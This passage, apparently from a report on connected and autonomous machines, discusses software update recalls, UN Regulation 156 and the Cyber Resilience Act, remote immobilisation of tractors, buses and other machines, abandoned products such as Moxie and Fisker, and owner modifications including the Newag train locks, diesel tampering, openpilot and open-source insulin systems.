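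### Why a learned driving policy is harder to test

The tractor's new speed limit is one number in one rule. Engineers can list the cases that matter: speeds just above and below 8 km/h, slopes with and without slip, and a failed slip sensor. They can read the code to see which other functions use the limit. The change could still have unexpected effects, but engineers have fairly few places to look for them.

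Retraining a learned driving policy on one situation can change its response to others, because the policy has no separate line of code for each situation. In a toy example with two weights, a car calculates a braking score by multiplying an object's size by 0.6 and its nearness by 0.6, then adding the results. It brakes if the score is at least 1.

A pole in the road has size 1 and nearness 0.5, so its score is 0.9 and the car fails to brake. A large sign beside the road has size 1.2 and nearness 0.2, so its score is 0.84 and the car correctly drives on. To make the car brake for the pole, training raises the weight for size to 0.8. The pole now scores 1.1 and the car brakes, but the sign scores 1.08. The car therefore also brakes for the harmless sign, and a vehicle following closely might hit the car from behind.

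An engineer can see the problem on paper when a model has two weights, but a real driving model has far too many for that, and nobody can list every scene it might encounter. Developers therefore replay recorded scenes, generate new ones in simulation, and compare the new model with the old one. They can also run the new model in the background on cars that the old model still drives, but this cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new model's driving.

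Rare events require the most evidence. To be 95% confident that a kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one, by the same rule of thumb. Waymo's total is over 200 million, but those miles are spread over many versions of its software, and the record of one version doesn't automatically apply to a retrained model. Simulation can add more miles, but they count only to the extent that the simulated world resembles the real one.

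A fixed module that caps the car's speed would not catch a mistake like the one with the sign, because braking does not take the car over the cap.

### Two updates that caused faults

In October 2025 an over-the-air update to the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, caused some vehicles to lose drive power. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed by the manufacturer, FCA US, covers 24,238 vehicles from the 2023 to 2025 model years. After the update, the car's wireless module might not communicate fully with the hybrid drive processor, which could then reset while the car was moving, without warning the driver.

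FCA received the earliest report it knew of on 10 October. On 14 October NHTSA called to say it had received over 200 complaints, and FCA opened an investigation the same day. By 15 October FCA had also found 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, but it knew of no accidents or injuries. It decided on 16 October that the vehicles had a safety defect and filed its defect report the next day.

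By then FCA had stopped the loss of power with an interim change to what the report calls "backend policy", about a week after the first report. FCA was still developing a permanent remedy when it mailed letters to owners on 20 November, according to *Safety Recall NHTSA · 25V710000* (2025), a copy of the recall entry.

If the 200 complaints came from different vehicles, at least 1 vehicle in 121 showed the fault within days. A staged release that began with 100 randomly chosen vehicles would have had about a 56% chance of including at least one such vehicle, and one that began with 500 would have had about a 98% chance. Because the complaints came so soon, a pause of less than a week after the first stage might have spared most of the owners. An automatic return to the old version would probably not have helped, because the fault appeared on the road, after installation.

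On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a faulty update to Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software that still requires a supervising driver. A break in communication between two chips could cause false collision warnings or sudden automatic braking. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, number 21V-846, covers 11,704 cars. Tesla began to withdraw the update within a day or so and had a corrected version in all but 17 of the cars by 29 October.

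Both companies acted within about a week, much faster than they could have recalled the cars to workshops. But the same wireless connection had spread the fault to thousands of cars before anybody understood it. Tesla sent the faulty update only to owners in an early-access programme, so the rest of its fleet was not affected, but 11,704 cars is a large first stage for software that can apply the brakes.

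### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 makes a manufacturer's update process a condition of selling vehicles in countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern the Jeep update there. The text reproduced in Glama's *un-r156.json* covers vehicles of categories M, N, O, R, S and T that permit software updates, including cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural tractors.

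An authority has to approve both the manufacturer's process, known as a software update management system, and each type of vehicle. For every update, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the manufacturer must record:

- the purpose of the update and the functions it may affect;
- whether it affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for it;
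- how, and under what conditions, the update may run;
- confirmation that it will run safely and securely, and that it has passed verification and validation.

The manufacturer would record that version 8 lowers the tractor's turning speed on slippery slopes, and would check whether this changes any result that the steering approval depends on.

The regulation also requires the vehicle to tell the user what an over-the-air update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it succeeded. If driving during installation would be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent it. According to slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the vehicle must also be able to restore the previous version after a failed update. Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company, adds that the vehicle must have enough power before an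 update starts.

Manufacturers can give approved software a number called RXSWIN so that inspectors can identify it. UL's *software update management systems according unece r156* gives the example of steering software, whose number begins with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal to revise the rules on these numbers, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026) states that the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026.

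These duties make it easier to trace a bad update and recover from a failed installation. They are less effective against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle behave badly, since the manufacturer itself confirms that its tests were adequate. The required records need not show a minimum number of test vehicles or a staged release. Judging how an update affects safety is also difficult in practice. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* reports many technical challenges in assessing the regulation's update systems under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics.

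### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer updates a vehicle but does not require the manufacturer to keep producing updates. The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, does require this, but only for security updates. It covers most products with software and a data connection, including robot vacuums and factory robots. It excludes cars covered by the EU's general vehicle-safety rules and medical devices such as insulin pumps, because they have their own legislation.

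The manufacturer must set a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. A factory robot that normally works for fifteen years should therefore get more than five. During the support period, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, unless it has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

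Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must provide security updates separately from changes to functions, so that an owner can install a security fix without losing a useful feature. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, and the user must be able to turn them off.

The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Most of them do not cover products that reach the market before then unless somebody substantially modifies the product later, so many machines now in use will never have a guaranteed support period under the Act. The duty to fix security flaws also does not cover ordinary faults in behaviour. The manufacturer must fix a flaw that lets a stranger control a robot vacuum over the internet, but if the vacuum keeps falling down the stairs, the owner has to rely on product-safety or consumer law.

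## Remote restriction, remote shutdown and the end of manufacturer support

A remote command restricts, stops or enables a machine over a network using software already on the machine, whereas an update replaces some of that software. Manufacturers often use the same connection for both. *BYD Shark 6* (2026), an account by the security company Fortify Labs of its research on a pickup truck, notes that carmakers can remotely run individual commands on their vehicles as well as deliver updates.

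A command can only trigger a function that the firmware already has. If a tractor's firmware can block the engine from starting, a command can switch the block on in seconds, and another can switch it off. If the firmware lacks that function, the manufacturer has to install it first. A company that can update a machine's power controls may therefore be able to stop the machine even if the machine was built without a shutdown command.

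### From authorisation to acknowledgement

Suppose a thief takes a driverless tractor from a leasing company's yard, and the leasing company asks the manufacturer to immobilise it. A well-designed system would handle the request like this:

1. An employee checks that the request really comes from the leasing company and that the serial number is right. A second employee approves it, because a mistake would stop somebody else's tractor.
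2. The manufacturer's server writes the command "block engine start" and adds the tractor's identity number, a sequence number and an expiry time. It signs the command and records who approved it.
3. The server sends the command over the mobile network. If the tractor is out of range, the command waits.
4. The tractor checks the signature, the identity number, the sequence number and the expiry time. The last two prevent an old command from taking effect again, or for the first time months later.
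5. A controller checks whether the tractor is moving. If it is, the controller waits for it to stop. It then stores the block in memory that keeps its contents without power, so that disconnecting the battery does not clear it.
6. The tractor returns a signed acknowledgement that the block is in place.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the network may have lost either the command or the reply, so the server has to send the command again. This is safe only if two copies have the same effect as one. For example, the server can safely repeat "block engine start", but a second copy of "reverse the current setting" would release the tractor.

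The most important safety check is whether the vehicle is moving. OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that General Motors says its OnStar service can prevent a stolen vehicle from restarting, or slow a moving one to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working.

### When the network fails

A thief can keep using a stolen tractor by keeping it out of range, because the shutdown command never arrives. A periodic licence check solves this problem by making the machine stop or lose some functions unless it renews a signed permit before the permit expires. The check can also stop or restrict an honest owner's machine if it loses its connection.

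| Measure | How it works | What happens when the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A command blocks the next start | An unlocked machine keeps running; a locked one stays locked, even after its owner recovers it |
| Location limit | The machine compares its position with a stored map | The limit still works, but the map goes out of date |
| Paid function | A signed file lists the functions that the owner has paid for | A permanent purchase continues; a subscription lapses on its expiry date |
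| Periodic licence check | The machine must keep renewing a permit | The machine runs until its permit expires |

The number of robots stopped by a server failure depends heavily on when they renew their permits. Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots have permits that last 30 days. If each robot renews only on the day its permit expires, and the expiry dates are evenly spread, a three-day server failure stops about 100 robots. If every robot renews daily, each has about 29 days left when the server fails, and none stops. However, a stolen robot can then work offline for up to 30 days. If the server never comes back, all 1,000 robots stop within 30 days under either arrangement.

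Whether a machine should stop depends on the consequences of stopping. A robot mower can stop on a lawn without hurting anyone, but an automated insulin pump that stopped whenever it lost its connection would endanger the wearer. A restriction could let a tractor finish the row and then block the next start. A drone cannot safely switch off in the air, and the Chinese drone maker DJI (2025) says its aircraft return home automatically if they lose contact with their controllers.

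Checking a licence before every use gives the owner the least protection. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*, a newsletter article from a foundation that campaigns for repair rights, describes an update to Echelon's exercise bikes and rowing machines, which had offered basic workouts offline. After the update, even those workouts needed a constant internet connection, so a broken home router could make a working bike unusable.

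### Flight limits that became warnings

DJI introduced location limits in 2013 to keep its drones away from airports, prisons and government buildings. From 13 January 2025, it replaced its own map of restricted zones in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots now get a warning in zones where the old system prevented flight. They apply the change by connecting the flight app to the internet and accepting the new data. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. DJI's statement is good evidence of what changed and when. The company did not give the number of aircraft affected, but said the system covers most of its consumer and professional drones.

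DJI argues that aviation authorities now publish their own maps and can identify drones in flight, and that the operator bears final responsibility anyway. The FAA does not require manufacturers to build in location limits, as a spokesperson confirmed in PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025).

The argument is weakest for drones under 250 grams, because their pilots can switch off Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone in flight (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). A week before that article, a DJI drone of this size damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The old limits were still in force, so the collision shows that they could fail, not that removing them caused harm. A warning will help a careful pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace, but a reckless pilot can ignore it.

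### The harvesters from Melitopol

The best-known report of remote immobilisation comes from the war in Ukraine. On 1 May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. According to CTV News's version of the report, the thieves could not turn the harvesters on when they got there because somebody had locked them remotely.

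The reported lock fits what connected machines can do, but it remains unconfirmed and the evidence is thin. DW notes that CNN relied on one unnamed source in the city. The figure of 27 is the number of machines stolen, some of which went only as far as a nearby village. The CNN report does not give the number locked or identify who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer rather than Deere, but it was summarising the same report.

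Even on this account, locking the machines did not get them back. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that harvesters would still fetch money as spare parts.

### Yutong buses: access without a known shutdown

A supplier that can disable a stolen machine may also be able to disable one that its owner has paid for. This concern arose on a large scale with city buses, although they have human drivers, in October 2025, when Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, published a test of two electric buses. Ruter examined a new bus from Yutong of China and a three-year-old bus from VDL of the Netherlands inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them.

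The Dutch bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong bus could, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Yutong could also access its bus's battery and power supply controls through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but reported no case in which it had done so. The cameras had no internet connection, so Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a set of documents from the Copenhagen authorities, concludes that nobody could drive the bus remotely.

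Yutong replied that software could not manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration, as reported in electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). That doesn't answer Ruter's main point, because a bus without battery power cannot leave the depot, even if its brakes are isolated. Yutong has also called a remote shutdown technically impossible. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a shutdown from China was technically possible, though it had no evidence that one had occurred, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. Britain has about 700 of the buses.

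Before Ruter published its test, Danish officials had looked for cases of electric buses being deactivated remotely. In a letter of 3 September 2025, the country's civil protection agency told Movia, the transport company for the Copenhagen region, that it knew of none. But it warned that a compromised component could give an attacker a way into every bus that shares it. Yutong made 262 of the 613 electric buses that Movia needed on a weekday, so a fault or attack that disabled all the Yutong buses would put 43% of those electric buses out of service.

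On 19 August 2026, Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) said in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* that the weakness could affect modern buses of every kind, whatever their fuel or country of origin. It thought Chinese actors were unlikely to attack their own country's vehicles directly, but could not rule out an attack on the fleet from some source.

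The ministry gave more weight to dependence on suppliers, who can stop buses by withholding parts or service, without sending any command. The Norwegian roads administration estimates that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. The ministry therefore proposed that public buyers spread their orders and buy a substantial share of buses from partner countries. It has not proposed a ban. Its consultation runs until 19 November 2026.

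In September 2026 the accounting firm EY assessed the buses on Movia's routes. It found real but manageable risks and no general difference between Chinese makers and others, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY used questionnaires and documents and tested no buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). Its assessment is useful evidence of how manufacturers document their security, but Ruter's test is better evidence of the remote access a bus allows, though it covered only one Yutong.

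For now, the operator can cut the manufacturer off simply by removing the SIM card, because the Yutong bus has a single connection between its critical functions and the outside world. Removing the card also disables other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Ruter is introducing a less drastic measure that delays incoming signals so that its staff can see an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

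### The F-35 and its mission data

The F-35 fighter has a pilot and so is not autonomous, but it shows how a buyer can depend on a foreign supplier even without a remote shutdown. After the United States paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, politicians and commentators in Europe began to claim that the United States could disable its allies' F-35s with a "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 programme office denied that one exists, and nobody has published evidence of such a switch or of a remote shutdown. However, the office has an interest in denying it, and most buyers cannot inspect all the code.

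The dependence on American software and data is much better documented. Before a mission, an F-35 loads files that its sensors use to recognise the radars and weapons it may meet. Staff at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare these files for many foreign buyers. Australia and Britain prepare their own in a shared laboratory, but it is on the same base. An F-35 with old files can still fly, but it becomes worse at recognising threats as opponents change their equipment.

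Allies also depend on the United States for maintenance. An American-run logistics system tracks faults and spare parts, and the US Government Accountability Office warned in 2016 that central parts of the system then in use had no backup, so a failure could take the whole fleet offline. The United States could weaken an ally's fleet over weeks or months by withholding data, updates and parts. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own systems, which suggests that a buyer with enough bargaining power, unlike a farmer buying one tractor, can reduce this dependence before signing the contract.

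### When the company closes or changes hands

A manufacturer can also end support because it has run out of money. Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800. The language models that produced Moxie's conversation ran on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a funding round had failed and that the company would close. It warned parents that the robot would stop working when the servers shut down.

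Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. Its only model, the Ocean, could still drive using its onboard controllers, but its app and software updates depended on Fisker's servers. American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to buy about 3,000 unsold Oceans. It then learned from Fisker that the cars' data could not be moved to a server that Fisker did not own. American Lease had to negotiate further access to Fisker's systems, which it could do because it was buying thousands of cars at once and Fisker still had staff. Individual owners formed an association to look for parts and technical help.

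Futurehome, a Norwegian maker of smart-home hubs, went bankrupt in 2025, but its servers kept running under new owners, who required the roughly 30,000 existing customers to pay $117 a year. Fight to Repair reports that, for customers who did not pay, an update disabled functions that had worked inside the home without an outside server. Moxie could not talk without a server, but Futurehome's hubs could have kept performing these functions locally.

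Google's treatment of its oldest Nest thermostats lies between the two. It planned to remove models from 2011 to 2014 from its apps on 25 October 2025. Owners would lose remote control and notifications, but could still set the temperature on the thermostat itself.

### Escrow, released code and local operation

Under software escrow, a manufacturer deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which must release it to named customers if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. The arrangement suits large buyers, such as a city ordering 300 buses, which can insist on it and pay engineers to use the code. A parent buying a robot is rarely a party to such a contract and could do little with the code alone.

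The deposit also has to contain enough to run the machine. For a driverless tractor, this means the firmware's source code, the server software, the build tools, the learned weights, the maps and permission to use other companies' components. The third party should check regularly that it can build a working version, since otherwise it may discover that the deposit is old or incomplete only after the engineers have left.

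Even with a complete deposit, the firmware lock would block repairs to the released code. Publishing the signing key would expose every tractor of that model to criminals, so a final update that lets each owner register their own key would be safer. The company has to prepare that update while it still has staff and working servers.

In its last weeks, Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that owners of its Moxie robot can run on a home computer in place of the company's servers, and an update that lets the robot connect to it. Families with some technical skill can therefore keep using the robot without Embodied, but they still need an account with an outside AI provider.

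Escrow would have been less useful against Futurehome's fee. The bankruptcy might have triggered a release, but the hubs still accepted updates from the new owners, who could remove functions before anyone had built an alternative. A contract could also make the loss of promised functions a trigger, but customers would still need a way to install the released software.

Local operation helps most owners more because it doesn't depend on anyone else after the company has gone. Louis Rossmann, a repair campaigner, argues that every smart device should have a local interface that lets its owner control it. He cites Venstar's thermostats, which work without an internet connection. He also offered $5,000 to anyone who restored the disabled functions of Futurehome's hubs. As that case shows, an update can take local operation away. Owners therefore also need to be able to refuse such an update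 without giving up security fixes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security fixes separately from such updates where technically feasible.

Local operation can replace manufacturer support for some machines but not all. A robot vacuum can store its map and clean a flat without a server, and a tractor can follow a field boundary offline. But a robotaxi needs current maps and people who can help when it gets stuck, and someone has to pay for both. It may be safer to fund an orderly withdrawal of such machines from service in advance, since a robotaxi that keeps driving on last year's map could injure someone.

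Disclosure would at least let buyers see the risk before they pay. The foundation behind Fight to Repair worked with Consumer Reports and two other groups to draft a model law that would require manufacturers to state how long they will support a connected product. A stated date would have warned buyers of old Nest thermostats, but it would have done little for Moxie buyers, because the robot's manufacturer ran out of money and could not have kept its promise.

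## Changes made by owners and independent specialists

Some owners change a machine without waiting for its manufacturer. They may want a repair the manufacturer hasn't authorised, a function it doesn't sell, or lower running costs. They have four main methods, which they sometimes combine.

### Four methods of changing a machine

| Method | Access it needs | What it can change | Safety functions it may disturb |
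|---|---|---|---|
| Changing permitted settings | The menu or service tool that the manufacturer supplies | Values within the range that the firmware allows | Any that rely on the value, such as a speed limit |
| Replacing firmware | A way to write to the controller, and either the signing key or a controller that fails to check signatures properly | Anything the controller does | Limits, fault detection and warnings on that controller |
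| Adding a device between controllers | The wiring, and a receiving controller that accepts the device's messages | Requests and sensor readings that pass along the wire | Any that use those messages, such as automatic emergency braking |
| Replacing the controller | The inside of the machine, and knowledge of every sensor and motor attached to the controller | Everything the old controller did | All of the old controller's, unless the builder recreates them |

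Even a permitted setting can weaken a safety limit. Suppose a tractor calculates its speed by multiplying the rate at which its wheels turn by their stored circumference. If a farmer fits wheels that are 10% larger without updating the stored value, the tractor will travel at 13.2 km/h when its controller calculates 12 km/h, so a 12 km/h limit will allow it to travel at 13.2 km/h.

An added device can get around a car's firmware lock by changing some of the messages that controllers exchange over shared wires and passing on the rest. Every controller still runs approved firmware, so secure boot detects no change. The receiving controller still enforces its own limits, such as the maximum steering force it will apply on request. Some newer cars block such devices by authenticating internal messages with secret keys.

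Replacing a controller gives the most freedom but takes the most work. OpenMower, an open-source project, replaces the main electronics of a mass-produced robot mower to give it precise satellite navigation. The original electronics stop the blade when somebody lifts the mower, so the new ones have to do that too.

### Trains that would not start

The best-documented dispute over an independent repair of this kind concerns the Impuls, a regional electric train from the Polish manufacturer Newag. The train has a driver, but its controllers determine whether the driver can make it move. Newag delivered 11 of them to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the railway of the Lower Silesia region, in 2017. In 2021 the railway invited bids for their heavy maintenance, and Newag lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). According to Newag's own account of the dispute, *Czy polska kolej jest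 bezpieczna?* (2025), price was the only criterion, and SPS had 60 working days to service each train.

By April 2022, seven months after signing the contract, SPS could not start the trains it had serviced. RAILTARGET reports that when SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of these trains to tow it away, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls failed in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

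SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million), according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. The railway sent trains back to Newag, which got them running but charged extra. Meanwhile, SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, to find out what was wrong.

### The conditions that Dragon Sector reported

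Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it, which means translating it back into a form that people can read. The group reported that the software stopped trains from moving under certain conditions, which differed from train to train. Press accounts of its findings list the following:

- The train had stood still for more than 21 days.
- Its satellite position lay within the area of an independent workshop. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* says that the train had to have been there for ten days.
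- It had travelled a million kilometres.
- Somebody had replaced certain parts without a serial number that the manufacturer had approved, a form of parts pairing.
- The date fell within a set period. One train, number 31WE-015, locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and released itself on the first day of the following month.

Several of these conditions match the maintenance schedule. Newag says that heavier inspections come after a million kilometres, and a service lasting up to 60 working days can easily keep a train still for more than 21 days. The November date matched an inspection that an independent workshop had planned for 2021, according to Woźniak's article *Newag admits*, first written for the Polish news site OKO.press.

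Some of the conditions are stronger evidence than others. A train waiting at its own depot for a spare part could also stand still for 21 days, and a manufacturer might defend a stop at a million kilometres as a way to enforce an overdue inspection. Storing the coordinates of competitors' workshops is much harder to explain innocently.

Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team considered the analysis trustworthy. An operations director at another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had experienced the problem only with these trains.

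### Newag's denial

Newag says it has never installed anything intended to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that it would have no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation it needs to sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software, documentation and licence. According to Newag, SPS asked it for an offer to start a train but never asked for a licence.

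Newag also says that an independent expert has since examined the software and found none of the reported mechanisms. Newag commissioned the audit, and wPolityce.pl's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports only the company's account of the result and does not name the expert.

The evidence for the locks is stronger than Newag's denial. Dragon Sector's explanation accounts for both the failures and the successful restarts. Newag has described its own restarts only as "diagnostics, verification, and validation", and Woźniak got no answer when he asked for details. Newag fairly points out that maintenance is a small share of its revenue, but it did compete for this contract. The evidence does not show which person or department wrote the code.

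### How service resumed

The controllers keep their program and their stored values, such as settings, in different kinds of memory. Dragon Sector unlocked the trains by changing particular stored values without changing the program, which would have required a full recertification before the trains could lawfully carry passengers. The group therefore did not fix trains whose locks depended on the program, such as 31WE-015, whose program had dates built in.

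Unlocking the trains was close to changing a setting, although Newag had never offered these values to the railway as settings. It was also a repair in the ordinary sense, because trains that could not move returned to normal operation (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*).

Newag objects that any unauthorised interference with a control system endangers passengers, and says altered trains should stay out of service until the software's licence holder has checked them. A wrong stored value can be dangerous, as the tractor's wheel size shows. But the danger depends on which values the group changed, and Newag has not shown that these affected braking or any other safety function.

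### What the lawsuit concedes

After the story became public in December 2023, Newag suggested that competitors might have altered its software. It later sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector for copyright infringement. According to a passage Woźniak quotes from the suit, "No modified Software was installed" as part of the group's work. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*, which relies on the repair company iFixit, gives the same account of Newag's position.

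The report of a concession therefore appears to be correct, but the concession covers only what Dragon Sector installed, not whether the locks existed. It is compatible with Newag's complaint that the group interfered with the control system by changing stored values. However, it undermines the suggestion that Dragon Sector's own software changes made the trains fail. The order of events also counts against that suggestion, since SPS hired the group because the trains would not start.

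Newag has a legal reason to make this concession. In *Top System*, case C‑13/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that Dragon Sector corrected no error, because it changed a stored value without changing the program. Newag concludes that decompiling was unnecessary and infringed copyright.

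Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without understanding the program. He compares this to a car that needs only one screw tightened, where the mechanic has to know which one. This seems a good answer to the claim that decompiling was unnecessary, but the court still has to decide whether disabling a lock by changing a stored value counts as correcting an error.

Newag's other argument, which may be harder to answer, is that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so neither the railway nor anyone working for it was entitled to decompile it. But the railway had bought trains that cannot run without this software. Krechetov and Savenkova report that Newag later gave operators a free licence, although that does not settle what rights the operators had in 2022.

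### The lawsuits and inquiries in 2026

Newag has two suits against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Newag is claiming over 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and over 5.1 million in Gdańsk, partly for harm to its reputation. In July 2024, SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime. The first hearing in the copyright case took place on 28 August 2024, when the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. In May 2026, Newag said its suits were still in progress.

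The official inquiries have not reached a public conclusion either. Poland's competition office opened explanatory proceedings into Newag's market practices. According to Newag, the office had declined to open an antitrust case in 2022 because it considered the matter a civil dispute over access to the software. Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* reports that a criminal investigation into the failures was still open in May 2026 and that Newag said none of its employees faced charges. Newag had also complained to prosecutors and the security services about interference with its trains.

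Newag accuses Paulina Matysiak, a member of Poland's lower house, the Sejm, of defaming it in remarks about the trains. A court in Tarnów rejected a civil suit against her because she has parliamentary immunity, according to wPolityce.pl's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*. Newag then asked the Sejm to lift the immunity, but the committee meeting planned for May 2026 to consider the request did not take place as scheduled.

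Dragon Sector's members face claims for millions of złoty after a repair that got the trains moving. The cost of these cases may lead other independent specialists to turn down similar work, whatever the courts decide.

### Diesel pickups without emission controls

A modern diesel pickup's exhaust system has a filter that traps soot and a catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The engine's firmware monitors both and can put the engine into limp mode, which restricts its power, if they fail. Owners who remove this hardware usually replace the firmware too, so that the engine still runs normally. They do this to avoid expensive repairs, save fuel or gain power. In the United States, the Clean Air Act prohibits both removing the hardware and replacing the firmware for this purpose.

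In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (November 2020), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners and workshops had removed emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of those originally certified with the controls. The EPA expected these trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles in excess of normal emissions over their lifetimes.

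The excess nitrogen oxides come to about one ton per altered truck. The EPA calculated that the alterations affected air quality as much as adding more than 9 million intact diesel pickups to the road, which is about 16 for each altered truck.

The EPA used evidence from its investigations of companies that made or sold tampering products to estimate how many trucks had lost their emissions controls. It then modelled how much more those trucks would emit than intact ones. It did not inspect a random sample of trucks, so the count could be too low, because it leaves out companies the EPA never investigated, or too high, because some of the products sold may never have been installed or may have been removed later. The estimate is good evidence that the problem is large, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

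The figures describe one kind of modification and do not show that replacing firmware is harmful in general. An owner may notice little of the harm, because the truck starts, pulls well and displays no warning while people who live near the road breathe the exhaust.

### openpilot

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. It runs on a device behind the windscreen that connects to the car's wiring. The device's cameras watch the road, a learned model calculates a path, and the device sends steering requests in place of those from the factory lane-keeping system. On many cars it also controls speed. The driver has to supervise it throughout, and an inward-facing camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

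The company first planned to sell a finished product. In October 2016 NHTSA asked it for information about the product's safety. Its founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and published the software a few weeks later.

A separate part of the system caps the steering force openpilot can request and gives control back when the driver brakes, much like the fixed module that could restrict a farmer's own software. It limits how suddenly openpilot can move the car but cannot detect whether openpilot is steering in the right direction. comma.ai's documentation warns that, on some cars, letting openpilot control the speed also disables the factory's automatic emergency braking.

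In the best-known independent assessment, from 2020, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports gave comma.ai's device 78 points, General Motors' Super Cruise 69 and Tesla's Autopilot 57. The testers particularly valued how well comma.ai's device kept drivers attentive. The result shows that a small company's add-on could compete with manufacturers' systems, but the scores measured performance and design, not crashes, and comma.ai has replaced the software many times since.

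In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and other independent researchers showed that patterns resembling dirt on the road could mislead openpilot's lane-centring. In their simulations, the car left its lane in about a second, before a typical driver would react. An attacker would have to prepare the road, so the result has little bearing on ordinary driving. The researchers could do this work because openpilot's code was public.

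No independent organisation appears to have published a crash rate for openpilot. According to comma.ai, users have driven more than 100 million miles with the software. American traffic averages only a little more than one death over that distance, which is too few for a comparison with openpilot. Less serious crashes would provide more data if somebody recorded them consistently and compared them with crashes on similar roads.

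### Open-source insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over time, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. Many people wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but with a basic pump the wearer still has to decide the doses.

From about 2015, people with diabetes and their families began publishing software that makes some of these decisions. A phone or small computer receives a glucose reading every five minutes, predicts how the level will change, and sets the pump to deliver more or less insulin. This is closest to replacing a controller, because the pump keeps its own firmware while the phone takes over decisions that the wearer or a manufacturer's automated system would otherwise make. Some early users needed older pumps with a security weakness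 that let another device send commands, which could also have let a stranger control the pump.

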